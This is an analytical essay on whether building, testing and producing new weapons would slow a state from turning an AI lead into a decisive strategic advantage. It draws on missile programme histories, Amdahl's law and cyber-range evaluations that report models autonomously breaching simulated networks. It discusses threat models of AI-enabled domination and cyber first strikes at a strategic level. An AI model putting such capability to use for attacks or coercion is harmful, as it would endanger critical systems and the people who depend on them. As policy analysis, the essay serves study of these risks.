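# How far building and testing new weapons would slow a decisive AI advantage

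## What a decisive AI advantage is, and how a new weapon reaches the field

A state with far better AI than its rivals might design better weapons than they can, possibly in weeks. It would still need to build, test and pay for the weapons, mass-produce them and train soldiers to use them. Strategists, AI researchers and defence engineers disagree about whether these slower steps would only delay a decisive military advantage or prevent it. The debate usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and superintelligence, meaning systems well beyond human ability that might follow AGI.

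The expectation of such an advantage has already influenced governments. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular together in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would seize lasting dominance. By that account, applying these ideas to the rivalry with China led the US to restrict China's access to chips in order to slow its progress.

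### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other advantages great enough for their holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis).

An actor with a decisive advantage might still not dominate the world. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. What counts as a decisive advantage also depends on the period. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination may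 also require much more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant party may have to be safe from any attack, present or future. By that standard, a state that could flatten a rival's cities would not be dominant if the rival kept a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after absorbing an attack.

An ordinary military edge falls far short of domination. Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States was more powerful than its opponents by every measure and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose Stone Age inhabitants have driven off every attempt at contact. This example is weaker, as Mateusz concedes, because industrial states have little to gain from the island. In intermediate cases, the United States might become strong enough to win an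 eventual war against a large coalition, but with sizeable losses, or it might bargain from a much better position without being able to dictate terms.

AI already provides ordinary military advantages. An article in Small Wars Journal credits Smart Maven, a US system that merges hundreds of data sources, with making targeting five times faster, and Anthropic's language model Claude with a further tenfold increase. The article says this made it possible to plan and execute more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. Even if the article is right, AI sped up the use of weapons against one much weaker state.

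A lead in AI itself means better models, more computing power or faster research, and a state could have all three while its navy carried the same missiles as before. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to enabling technologies that go into many other things, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, and contrasts it with a missile or a submarine. A lead in AI may also be small. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) notes that if every developer has access to the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in computing power and data.

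The atomic bomb is the usual historical comparison, and it shows that inventing a powerful weapon may not bring a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by using its few bombs on Soviet cities and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941–42, and that bombers would have had to get past its air defences. Nobody can test either claim, but neither participant doubted that the bomb worked. They disagreed about whether the United States had enough bombs and whether they would reach their targets.

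### From a need to a trained unit

Consider a generic anti-ship missile. It has a motor, an airframe, a seeker that finds the target, a computer that steers, and a warhead.

The process starts with a need. For example, naval officers and intelligence analysts may notice that a rival's ships can shoot down the missiles now in service. They then write down how far and how fast a replacement must fly, and which aircraft must carry it. Most of this work is reading and arguing, though the information comes from physical sources such as radars, satellites and returning crews.

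Scientists in government, university and company laboratories then do research to find out whether the underlying science works. If the missile is to fly faster, its nose needs a material that survives the heat, so someone has to make samples and heat them. This research requires furnaces, wind tunnels and laboratories equipped to handle propellant.

In the design stage, a manufacturer's engineers turn the results into drawings, parts lists and software. They do nearly all of this work on computers, so AI affects this stage most directly. Design automation is software that generates and improves engineering designs with little human work. It often relies on a surrogate model, which is a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. With one, an engineer can compare thousands of fin shapes in the time a full simulation takes for a few. Once hardware exists, engineers can also use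 a digital twin, a computer model of a particular product that they keep up to date with data from the real one.

Technicians build the first prototypes largely by hand. They need machine tools, moulds, parts from outside suppliers and buildings where they can safely work with explosives. A test flight usually destroys the missile.

Developmental testing follows, in which engineers look for faults in the design and fix them. They bolt the motor to a stand and fire it. They carry the seeker under an aircraft's wing to see what it detects, and eventually they launch whole missiles at a test range. The range needs empty sea and airspace, tracking radars, receivers for the missile's data, and target ships or drones. When engineers find a fault, they return to the design, but sometimes there is no fix. The US Navy's electromagnetic rail gun fired projectiles at hypersonic speed in tests, but the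 barrel wore out quickly, the rate of fire was slow and ships had too little electrical power to spare. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review.

Operational testing determines whether the missile would work in combat. Military users fire it under realistic conditions, with jamming, decoys and bad weather, and without the designers' help. This takes more missiles, along with ships, aircraft, trained crews and a force to play the enemy.

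Defence officials and legislators then decide whether to buy the missile and how many to order. For this they need money and test results, but no laboratory or factory. They often order a small first batch while testing continues, and the other stages also overlap and repeat.

Production needs tooling, raw materials, electronics, explosives, skilled workers and a long chain of suppliers. According to Horowitz, an F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts. A missile has far fewer, but a shortage of one part can still stop production.

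Finally, units train crews to store, load, maintain and fire the missile. Commanders also have to learn what to do with it, which is easy to overlook. For example, the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first thought of its aircraft as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and US navies used it as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval war.

Fielding time is the time from the decision to develop a weapon until forces have it in useful numbers. Initial operational capability, the usual US measure of delivery, is the point at which a first unit can use the weapon. That point can come well before fielding is complete, so officials may count a missile as delivered while the stockpile is still too small for a war.

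### The argument that the physical steps protect rivals

In *Steel, Sweat, and Silicon*, Sean Lavelle (2025) argues that AGI would change which inputs are scarce in this sequence. Lavelle is a US Navy aerospace engineering duty officer who founded a military software team, and he wrote the essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks skilled human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every step of weapons development. If AGI makes intelligence abundant, the scarce inputs become those AGI cannot supply by thinking: laboratories, production lines, test ranges and the networks that bring data back from combat.

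Lavelle gives the example of a revolutionary material that an AI might propose but a laboratory would have to synthesise and measure. An AI might also design a new aircraft almost at once, but a manufacturer would then have to reconfigure assembly lines, find raw materials and hire tradespeople, since general-purpose robots are still clumsy at much of the work. He also cites the P-51 Mustang, which succeeded in the Second World War only after pilots reported its poor range and altitude performance and engineers fitted the Merlin engine. Lavelle wants the United States to prepare by paying for flexible factories, more test capacity and satellite links to its forces, and by steadily buying cheap, short-lived weapons.

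Lavelle's opinion piece gives no figures for how long each stage takes or how much of that time AI could save. He writes that AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, and he expects countries that have mastered the physical side to hold "a decisive edge", so he does not rule out a decisive advantage. An argument that the delay protects rivals has to add to his account of the bottleneck, and in full it needs six premises.

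1. A decisive advantage needs new physical weapons. If software alone could disable every rival, factories and test ranges would not matter. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, mentions one such route in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*: a superintelligence might cripple an adversary's command and control by cyber attack.

2. AI speeds up thinking far more than physical work. An AGI might finish a missile design in days, but rocket propellant would take as long as before to cure, and a flight test would still need a free range and suitable weather.

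3. Simulation cannot replace most tests. Engineers check a simulation by verification, which asks whether it solves its equations correctly, and by validation, which compares its predictions with measurements of the real thing. A radically new weapon has few measurements to compare with.

4. The delay is physical and not merely bureaucratic. Large US programmes take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. If most of that time goes on paperwork and budget cycles, a frightened government could skip much of it.

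5. Making enough weapons takes years. Germany's V-2 missile and Me 262 jet fighter were well ahead of ordinary weapons of the Second World War. They also arrived late and cost so much that they drained resources from conventional arms, and *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* judges that the gains did not make up for the loss.

6. Rivals can use the time. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets, and its officials assumed that American miniaturisation would stay unrivalled for a generation. The Soviet Union soon built its own version and put it on heavier missiles that carried more warheads.

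Some premises matter more than others. If the first is false, the length of the weapons process hardly matters. The third and fifth are partly substitutes, since a long production run would hold up a new missile even if simulation replaced every test. The sixth is the reason a delay would offer protection, and Wang stresses it most. He judges that China is behind the United States in AI "but not by years". He also thinks that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States may not keep a monopoly, just as it could not keep one over the atomic bomb.

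### The opposing case

Opponents of this argument claim that AI could shorten every stage, including the physical ones. They also claim that even a long delay would leave the leader ahead.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". An independent *Summary of Situational Awareness* attributes this advantage to a massive acceleration of all science and technology. If that is right, factories and test equipment, which are also technologies, would improve along with missiles. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, Zweibelson (2026) goes further and expects an "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought and the future of war.

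Time could be saved at several stages. Researchers could choose their experiments better and so need fewer of them. Engineers could settle most design questions by simulation and keep their limited test flights for the rest. A government in a hurry could build more test ranges, run tests side by side, and order missiles before testing ended, accepting that some would be faulty. In the factory, robots could build more robots. The key measure would then be the doubling time, the time in which output or the stock of machines doubles. If it is short enough, even a small automated industry becomes a large one within a few years. Crews could do much of their training on simulators while the first missiles were still being built.

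*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* is a useful source here because it does not advocate racing. It accepts that the stages come in a fixed order, since manufacturing systems are harder to develop than software and new weapons can't be deployed at scale until there is the capacity to produce them. But it leaves open how long this would take, because swift progress in AI could "collapse timelines" without changing the order. That seems the most defensible version of the claim, because it accepts that a superintelligence would still need factories and limits the dispute to how fast someone could build them.

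A delay that falls equally on both sides does not shorten a lead. Suppose one state starts work on a missile nine months before its rival. If both need five years to field it, the first state has the missile nine months before the other. If both need only one year, the gap is still nine months. The rival benefits from the delay only if something else works in its favor. It might steal the design, use better factories to field the missile faster, or act with the weapons it already has.

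Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a short technological lead might be enough for a decisive advantage. In a later review that sets out the reasoning more carefully, he supposes that a 30-year lead was enough for domination during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that size are common today. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a company could gain such an advantage, but agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war "handily", in less and less time as progress accelerates.

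Kokotajlo then realized that he had wrongly assumed the leader would keep its lead. A lead measured in time shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If nine tenths of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The same would happen to the leader's lead if nine tenths of its new ideas were public discoveries. He withdrew the argument, though he still thinks a lead of that size would probably be enough if a state could keep it.

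His estimate is a guess from history, and he says he has not investigated it in detail. It also assumes that progress in the power to win wars speeds up as much as progress in the ideas behind it. One reader of the review objected to a similar assumption, arguing that it is unusually easy to turn ideas into capability in software, but a strategic threat must eventually exist outside software. If ideas arrive a hundred times faster but missiles still take years to field, a side with a four-month lead in ideas would get its new missiles four months earlier, but only after those years of work. For most of that time, both sides would be fighting with the weapons they had before.

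## Whether a decisive advantage needs new weapons

While a leading state waits years for new missiles, it can use its AI on the computers, sensors and weapons it already owns. The argument that the time needed for building and testing protects rivals assumes that AI on existing hardware would not be enough for a decisive advantage. Whether that is true depends on how the state pursues the advantage, because some routes need no new hardware and others need a new industry.

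### Four kinds of route

| New hardware needed | Examples | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cyber attack, codebreaking, intelligence analysis, war planning | Gaining access to targets, collecting data |
| None, but new software on existing weapons | Better radar processing, resistance to jamming, more autonomy | Checking the software and getting it to units |
| Cheap hardware | Small drones, decoys, simple sensors | Parts, factories, constant replacement |
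| Wholly new systems | A new missile, aircraft or missile defence | Every stage from laboratory to training |

The routes in the first row still depend on hardware, but a leading AI power already has what they need, such as data centres and satellites. They are also limited by what that hardware can do. An AI might find a rival's mobile missile launchers that human analysts had missed in satellite images, but it could not find a launcher that no sensor had recorded. Planning is similarly limited by the supply of munitions. Even if AI did speed up the US strikes in Iran, the strikes relied on munitions that factories had already made, and faster planning uses up that stockpile sooner.

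Cheap hardware reaches the field much faster than a new aircraft, but armies lose it quickly. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that both sides in Ukraine answer drones with jammers and nets, so an AI-directed drone force would need constant resupply. The cases in the first two rows are therefore the main challenge to the claim that a decisive advantage needs new weapons.

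### The wonder weapon

The best-known version of the challenge comes from RAND, a US public policy research organisation. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might lead to the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon". His testimony draws on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.

Mitre's example is software, though the phrase brings to mind the V-2. He describes a capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy cyber defences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to retaliate by cyber attack. The wording echoes Cold War strategy, in which a splendid first strike meant destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before it could launch them. Mitre asked the senators what they would do if an AI company announced a model that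 could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers.

This sort of weapon would avoid the hardware delay because it has no propellant to cure, needs no assembly line, and costs almost nothing to copy.

But Mitre claims less than the name suggests. The strike he describes would stop the victim from retaliating with a cyber attack, but not with any missiles that still worked. He expects it to upset the military balance "in key theaters", which falls far short of world domination, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", so in March 2025 he was describing something not yet found. He also told the senators that, judging by the history of military innovation, adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it first.

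### What AI can do to a computer network

The evidence has become much more concrete since then. Much of it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack without human help.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

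A month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around the computers that run industrial machinery, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had finished before. AISI separately tracks the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The two newest models in May exceeded both trends. They also solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so AISI could no longer use those tasks to find the models' limits.

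In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the top level in its framework for grading dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version of the framework, Critical covered models that could attack well-defended real-world systems without human help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but the evaluators saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one.

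AISI then tried a harder simulation. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The simulation had taken five months to design, build and secure.

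Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Ten thousand such runs would cost about $1.7 million, roughly the price of one cruise missile. Quantity is therefore hardly an obstacle for cyberattacks, though it can delay a missile force for years.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and the network was small and had no real users. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies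 Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That seems fair, but breaking into one company's network is still far easier than doing the same to the armed forces of every rival at once.

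Codebreaking is another route that needs no new weapon. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 three US government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency, one of the three, separately called the discoveries and quantum computing a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

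In this case the defender faces the hardware delay. Agencies have to upgrade equipment as well as software to replace weak encryption, and meanwhile their adversaries are storing intercepted messages in the hope of reading them later. The companies told the US government, which issued a public warning. A state that wanted an advantage would have kept quiet and read its rivals' messages. It would then know their plans, but would still need a way to defeat their forces.

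### Can states isolate their critical systems?

Weisiger expects precautions against human hackers to work against AGI too. His main example is the air gap, which physically separates a computer from outside networks. He says an AGI would have no reliable way to get around it.

The word "reliable" matters because attackers have crossed air gaps before. The Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, although the plant's control systems had no internet connection. It probably got in on a portable drive. An air gap therefore forces the attacker to find a person or a supplier to carry the software in. An AI could help choose and deceive that person, but this takes time and can fail in ways that more computing power does not fix.

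A bigger weakness is that many important systems have no air gap. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC warns in its annual report that energy and other critical sectors rely on old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet. Owners could disconnect some of these systems, and the NCSC advises doing so with old systems they cannot patch or monitor. But a modern military cannot isolate everything, since its radars, aircraft and headquarters must exchange data to fight. Isolation is therefore a good defence for a few vital systems, especially nuclear forces, but a poor one for the power grids, railways and supply depots that a war also depends on.

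### Does the damage last?

Another reply is that cyber attacks cause temporary disruption, so an attacker has to follow up with physical force. A recent case fits this. On 27 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions announced that some of its online services were disrupted, and it later confirmed a cyber attack. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though officials were still investigating. Regular benefit and pension payments continued. But this was one attack on one ministry by unknown people, and a state at war could attack repeatedly and target the engineers' recovery work.

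Even a brief disruption could matter if forces were ready to exploit it. If a state blinded its rival's air defences for six hours, its existing aircraft could destroy them in that time, making the damage permanent. The reply is right that physical force has to follow the disruption, but existing weapons could provide that force.

Russia tried something similar in February 2022. About an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, it disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukraine's forces relied on. The Ukrainians found other ways to communicate, and the Russian army failed to take Kyiv. The cyber attack itself worked. Russia's army was not good enough to take advantage of it, but a stronger army might have been.

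### Does the historical record still count?

Weisiger also observes that no cyber attack has ever disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities. He wrote this in November 2025, five months before AISI reported that a model had completed The Last Ones, so his evidence comes mostly from attacks by humans.

How far the earlier campaigns are a guide to what AI could do depends on why they fell short. If the attackers had too few skilled people, AI removes that limit. They may also have struggled to learn how thousands of unfamiliar systems fitted together, to keep their access secret until they needed it, and to do damage faster than the victim's engineers could repair it. AI would help with all of these, but it would also help the defenders.

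So far, AI has mostly made familiar cyberattacks cheaper. IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that the attackers used old weaknesses and did nothing ordinary hackers could not do. The attacks were new in their speed, persistence and low cost. This record is a good reason to doubt that today's models could disable a major power. It is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the NCSC was describing people with widely available tools rather than a government with a far better model that nobody else has.

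A lead in cyber capability might also be short. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls the first mover's advantage "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. In his view, the first mover can repair its own software before others attack it, and can plant hidden means of attack in opponents' systems to deter them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how quickly others catch up. AISI found in 2025 that they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber capability, and Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months. A lead of a few months is easily long enough for a cyber strike, though far too short for a missile programme.

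### A software update in wartime

New software can also improve weapons that are already in service. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the US Army used Patriot missiles against Iraqi Scuds. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and made a tiny rounding error when it converted the count to seconds. The error grew as the system ran, reaching about a third of a second after 100 hours, according to a 1992 investigation by the US General Accounting Office. Because Scuds move so fast, the radar was then searching more than 600 metres from the right place.

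The Army received Israeli data that revealed the problem on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. The software took until 26 February to reach Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in a war zone. The day before, a Scud had hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have defended them had been running for more than 100 hours.

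The correction took five days to write and ten to deliver. An AI might have found the fault in minutes, and a secure data link could now deliver many such updates within hours, so the fifteen days might shrink to one or two. Every battery with a link would improve at almost the same time. A state with thousands of modern weapons would gain much more from this than a state with a few old ones.

But the hardware limits what an update can do. The corrected software helped the Patriot aim as its designers had intended, but it did not give the missile a bigger motor or add missiles to the launcher. To destroy targets by direct collision, the Army needed a new interceptor, which the first unit received in 2001, a decade after the war. More ambitious software, such as the AI that has flown a modified F-16 in tests, could make an old aircraft more effective, but the aircraft would have the same range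 and carry the same weapons. Such an update also needs careful checking, because a fault would spread to every weapon as fast as an improvement would.

### What could be decisive without new hardware

World domination in Bostrom's sense is the least likely result. The leader would have to disable every rival's nuclear forces at once, including isolated systems, and keep them disabled. It could not safely rehearse this, because an attempt on the real systems might reveal the plan, and a simulation would include only what its spies had learned. A cyber strike, like an untested missile, might therefore fail when used, and failure could bring nuclear retaliation. A superintelligence might find a way, but no public test comes close to showing that it could.

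Victory in a particular war is more plausible. If two states had similar forces, a few days of blinded radars and disrupted supply lines might decide the outcome, especially if one side's weapons had just received better software. The leading state could also coerce weaker states by repeatedly shutting down their power or banking, since a state without nuclear weapons would have few ways to hit back. That might let it dominate its region, though it would still be unable to coerce other nuclear powers.

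The leader could also use cyber attacks to buy time. Stuxnet destroyed equipment that Iran then had to replace, though it did not defeat Iran. A state with much better tools might repeatedly sabotage its rivals' AI laboratories and arms factories while its own factories built new weapons. The decisive advantage would still come from the new hardware, but the rivals could no longer count on catching up while it was being built. However, a nuclear-armed rival might notice the sabotage, treat it as an act of war, and respond before the new weapons were ready.

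## How much time is saved when only the thinking gets faster

A state that uses cyber attacks to hold its rivals back still has to build its own new weapons before the rivals recover. How long that takes depends on the premise that AI speeds up thinking far more than physical work. The basic calculation is short. Suppose a weapons programme has several stages, one after another. If stage i takes time tᵢ and AI makes it sᵢ times faster, the stage now takes tᵢ/sᵢ, and the whole programme takes

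T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

A stage that AI cannot speed up has s = 1 and keeps its full length.

### A limit first noticed in computers

This is a version of Amdahl's law. In the 1960s many engineers hoped to speed up computers by dividing the work among many processors. In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* that not all of the work could be divided. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary use went on managing data, and these apparently had to run in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share, but probably not cut it to a third. Extra processors could therefore make the machine at most five to seven times faster.

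Amdahl's paper contains no formula, but *Moore's Law*, a teaching page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives the usual modern one. If processors can share a fraction P of the work, the whole job runs at most 1/(1 − P) times as fast as on one processor, however many are used.

### Twelve years of an imaginary missile

In this example, the anti-ship missile discussed earlier takes 12 years, about the US average in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by Congress's audit office. The division into stages below is invented for illustration.

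| Stage | Years today | Thinking 10 times faster | Physical stages also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Prototype | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Testing | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Decisions | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First production | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **7.5** | **4** |

Design and decisions take five of the twelve years, and making them ten times faster saves four and a half. Making them a hundred times faster would save only about five months more. Even if they took no time, the missile would still take seven years. So if AI only replaced the designers and officials, a superintelligence would finish the missile hardly any sooner than a competent AGI.

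By contrast, merely doubling the speed of the physical stages saves another three and a half years. Amdahl similarly argued that effort spent on parallel processing in computers is wasted unless the sequential part speeds up by nearly as much.

The answer also depends on what each stage contains. Testing includes a lot of desk work, because engineers plan each flight and go through the data. If a third of the seven physical years is desk work, the 7.5 years fall to 5.4. Design includes waiting for wind-tunnel runs and material samples. If that waiting takes up one of the four design years, the 7.5 years rise to 8.4.

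### The same sum for a real missile

The US Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM) happened to take almost exactly as long as the imaginary missile. Mayer (1993) gives the dates of AMRAAM's main milestones in *The Development of the Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile*, a RAND case study.

| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Competing prototypes | November 1978 to December 1981 | 3 years 1 month |
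| Full-scale development, up to approval for production | December 1981 to June 1987 | 5 years 6 months |
| Production, up to first delivery | June 1987 to October 1988 | 1 year 4 months |
| First delivery to initial operational capability | October 1988 to January 1991 | 2 years 3 months |

The dates mark official decisions, and the first two periods each mix design, building and testing, so they don't show how much of the time was spent thinking. But even if AI had cut the time before June 1987 to zero, the first unit would still have waited three years and seven months for a usable missile if the rest had gone no faster. A less extreme guess is that thinking took up half of the first two periods. In that case, thinking ten times faster would have cut the programme from 12.2 years to about 8.3.

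### What extra intelligence is worth

This section has so far assumed that the thinking speeds up while the physical work stays the same. A clever enough designer might change the physical work instead of waiting for it.

Economists use the term "marginal return" for the extra output from one more unit of labour or capital when everything else stays the same. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes.

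Amodei lists five things that can limit intelligence in this way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and machines run at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power predicts them only slightly further ahead.
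- **People.** Laws, habits and governments can hold up a technology that works.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

The first two probably matter most for the missile. Its propellant has to cure, and if nobody has measured how a new nose material wears away at high speed, an AI has little to calculate from.

However, Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, though never around physical laws. Researchers might use cells in a dish for experiments that used to require live animals, or physicists might build a bigger accelerator sooner. He therefore rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

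The physical stages would get faster while the programme was under way. Suppose AI makes thinking ten times faster immediately, but takes three years to produce the equipment that doubles the speed of physical work. A missile begun on the first day would take five and a quarter years, while one begun three years later would take four. The first new weapons would benefit least, which matters because a leader wants new weapons before its rivals catch up.

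Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on automated industry, also says that some technologies might not advance faster until industry has grown, because progress in them depends on physical infrastructure for experiments.

Amodei sells AI, and his essay is mostly about human welfare rather than weapons. His most specific estimate is that more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. As evidence, he points out that a few people make most such discoveries, often years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see how to use it. Weapons research may well have similar missed opportunities. But his estimate concerns discoveries, and most of the missile's seven years of physical work come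 after the discovery.

### Running stages together

The simple sum also leaves out overlap between stages. If the factory starts a year before testing ends, the total falls from 7.5 years to 6.5. Some tests can also run at the same time. Suppose two of the three testing years go to independent trials, such as storing missiles in the cold and launching them from different aircraft. Four teams working at once could finish these in six months, saving another year and a half.

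Weapons programs can overlap development with production without AI. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988) describes several advantages of doing so, including lower overheads and less risk that a weapon will soon be obsolete.

If starting production early saves one year but a fault found later adds two, starting early saves time on average only when the chance of such a fault is below one half.

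The US Air Force lost this gamble with the AMRAAM missile. In 1978 a senior commander cut the planned development time from 90 months to 70, so that F-16 fighters going to Europe in 1986 could carry it. He did this mainly by dropping pilot production (a small trial run before full manufacture) and moving some development work forward into the prototype phase. The Air Force told Congress that a slightly longer version of the plan had a 60–70% chance of success.

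Hughes and Raytheon were each supposed to fire ten prototypes. Hughes had fired three and Raytheon five when the Air Force ended the competition on schedule, although neither had a stable design. Hughes won the contract and fell behind almost immediately. The first missiles were due in 1985 under the compressed plan and in 1987 under the slower plan it replaced, but they arrived in October 1988.

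Mayer concludes that overlapping development is inappropriate for technically risky programmes, though he mainly blames managers for promising too much. *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules* (Drezner and Smith, 1990), a broader RAND study, is more encouraging about ambitious schedules. It found no strong link between how long a programme was planned to take and how well it kept to schedule. AI could produce designs with fewer faults, which would make overlapping stages sensible more often. But a weapon new enough to be decisive would probably also be one of the riskiest to rush.

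When work runs in parallel, faster thinking can also save less than the simple sum suggests. *Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate, 2016), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that the largest of several limiting factors sets a programme's minimum length. It finds some evidence that software has become that factor in the most software-heavy US weapons.

Suppose the software for an aircraft takes eight years to develop and the hardware, which engineers develop at the same time, takes six. Programming ten times faster would cut the software work to less than a year, but the programme would still take six years because of the hardware. If the hardware had been the slower part, faster programming would not have shortened the programme at all.

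### Fewer rebuilds

Improving designs could save more time than producing them faster, because a designer whose first attempt is closer to right avoids some of the building and testing that follows failed prototypes.

In the imaginary programme, prototypes and testing together take five years. Suppose these are five one-year rounds, each with about five months of building and seven of testing. If better designs need only two rounds, the five years become two. With thinking already ten times faster, this cuts the missile's total time from 7.5 years to 4.5, even though nobody builds or tests anything faster. Keeping all five rounds but doubling the speed of every physical stage would do only slightly better, at 4 years. Doing both would take 2.5 years.

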